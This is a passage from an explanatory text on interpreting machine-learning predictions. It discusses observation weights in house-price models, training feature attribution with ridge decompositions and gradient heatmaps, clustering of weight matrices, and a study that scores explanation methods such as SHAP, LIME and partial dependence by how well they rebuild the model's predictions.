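A simple remedy is to report the share of the total weight that the list covers. For non-negative weights that sum to one, the effective number of observations, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, is also useful. It equals 2,000 for 2,000 equal weights and 1 when a single observation has all the weight. It shouldn't replace the share, though. If one sale has half of the weight and 1,000 others split the rest equally, the effective number is about 4, but a list of four sales would cover at most 50.15% of the weight.

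### Which part of the observation mattered

A high weight on a past sale does not show whether the sale matters because of the home's floor area, location or year of construction. An analyst could easily notice that the homes in ten influential sales all have gardens and wrongly conclude that gardens raise the model's predictions.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine the two kinds of attribution by asking which part of which training example mattered. They begin with ridge regression, where the weight of an observation splits exactly into one term per feature:

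$$w_i(x) = \sum_k x_{ik}\,a_k(x), \qquad a(x) = (X'X + \lambda I)^{-1}x.$$

In one example, the true outcome is the sum of two features. The second feature is zero in all but one training observation, which has a first feature of zero and a second feature of $c$. The query's first feature is also zero. If $c = 1$, the query's second feature is 2 and the penalty is 0.1, the model predicts 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82. The whole prediction comes from the second feature of the one training observation where that feature is nonzero.

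The split is less clear-cut with an intercept because its terms, like contributions, depend on what counts as zero. In the five-point regression, the observation at x = 10 has a weight of 0.32 at the query x = 5. With the inputs as given, 0.12 of this comes from the intercept and 0.20 from the input. Subtracting the mean from the inputs leaves the model and its predictions unchanged, but 0.20 then comes from the intercept and 0.12 from the input.

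For neural networks, Bacha and George score a training image by the cosine similarity between its loss gradient and the query's. They chose this score partly because influence functions kept returning the same atypical images for different queries. They then calculate how the score changes with each pixel of the training image, which produces a heatmap.

To test the heatmaps, they kept only the highest-scoring 20% of an image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. Over 1,000 pairs of images, this lowered the query's loss by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70% of the pixels. Training for one more step is a much weaker test than retraining without those pixels.

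Another experiment shows why it can help to look at features within the training examples. Bacha and George added a red square to all the training images of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A standard feature attribution highlighted the sheep in the test image, since there was no square to highlight, but the heatmap of the most influential training image highlighted the square.

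A price model could make a similar mistake if, for example, one agency's code appeared on all the expensive sales in the training data. However, all the tests with networks used image classifiers, and the method requires scores that change smoothly with the training inputs, which tree ensembles don't have. Changing a past sale's floor area by a square metre usually keeps the sale in the same leaves, so the derivative is zero even if floor area determined every split.

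### What all the rows show together

Single rows are limited, but the full matrix, combined with the training outcomes, reproduces every training prediction. It also shows how each prediction would change if any training outcome changed while the model's structure stayed fixed. Its overall pattern can reveal how the model divides up the data.

In the earlier dataset, five observations are at x = −10, one is at 0 and five are at +10. For a prediction at x = 10, a straight line gives each of the five observations there a weight of 0.19, and a narrow-kernel model gives each 0.20. Both models give the five at the other end weights close to zero. At x = 0, however, the kernel model gives the middle observation a weight of 0.91, while the line gives each of the eleven observations 0.09. Explanations of predictions at x = 10 alone would suggest that the two models work in much the same way.

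The kernel model's full matrix has three separate blocks, one per location, with almost no weight between them. The line's matrix doesn't separate this way, because its middle row puts weight on observations at both ends.

Geertsema and Lu plot the weight matrices of boosted trees for three datasets after sorting the rows and columns by hierarchical clustering, which places similar observations next to each other. The plots show blocks along the diagonal, each containing observations that share leaves in many trees and therefore have large weights in one another's predictions. An analyst could describe the houses in each block and explain one typical valuation per block, which would be a far better basis for a summary than ten arbitrary valuations. If the dataset is so large that the full matrix takes up too much memory, it makes more sense to cluster a random sample of rows.

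Averages are also more informative within a region than over the whole dataset, because the overall average cancels differences between regions that a description of the model should contain. In the five-point regression, every observation has an average weight of 0.20 over the five training inputs. Over the four inputs from 1 to 4, the observation at x = 10 has an average weight of 0.02 and the one at x = 1 has an average of 0.29. At x = 10, their weights are 0.92 and −0.16, respectively.

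### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

If a set of explanations describes a model well, we should be able to predict the model's output from them. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use this idea to test explanation methods. They convert a method's output into one curve per feature, read each curve's value at a new input, add up the values and compare the total with the black box's prediction. They fit only one constant, which sets the overall level, so fitting cannot make up for a poor explanation.

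Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods. Partial dependence plots show the average prediction when a feature is set to a given value in every row of the data. Accumulated local effects add up small changes in the prediction over narrow ranges of a feature. SHAP and LIME produce scores for single predictions, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged those scores within 20 ranges of each feature to get curves. Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, the rebuilt predictors had these average R² values against the black box on held-out data.

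| Method | Intact curves | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 |

Shuffling the values along each curve made every method worse than always predicting the black box's average output, so the test does respond to the content of the explanations. LIME's low score is partly due to scale. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed one fitted multiplier per feature, LIME's score rose to 0.76, compared with 0.82 for SHAP.

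Whether SHAP or partial dependence summarizes the model better depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary that leaves out interactions between features. In five simulated datasets with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence. SHAP did better on the real datasets because their features are correlated. Even SHAP's explanations of many single predictions left a fifth of the variation in the black box's output unexplained, partly because a sum of separate curves cannot represent interactions.

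Selbæk and Hammer also checked whether common measures of explanation quality can detect damage. They added increasing amounts of noise to the curves, or shuffled them, and counted how often each measure gave the intact version a better score. Their own test did so in 97% of cases and faithfulness correlation, an established measure, in 98%, a difference that could be chance. Infidelity, another popular measure, gave the shuffled curves a better score about two thirds of the time. Measures of simplicity or sparsity gave the damaged version a better score in most cases.

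The study does not cover observation scores, and extending it to them is difficult. Predicting a new house's price by averaging the summed contributions from nearby explained houses would not test the scores. The contributions add up to the model's prediction for each house, so the result is an average of nearby predictions, however the explanation divides them among past sales. Even invented contributions would produce the same price predictions if they had the same totals. Selbæk and Hammer warn against the equivalent calculation for SHAP. A meaningful test of observation weights has to change some training outcomes and check whether the weights predict the new output, as in Geertsema and Lu's perturbation test.

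A kernel surrogate is easier to test because it is already a function that an analyst can compare with the black box at new inputs. The analyst needs the signed coefficients to do this, because the final scores of Ghidini and colleagues are not enough to rebuild the surrogate.
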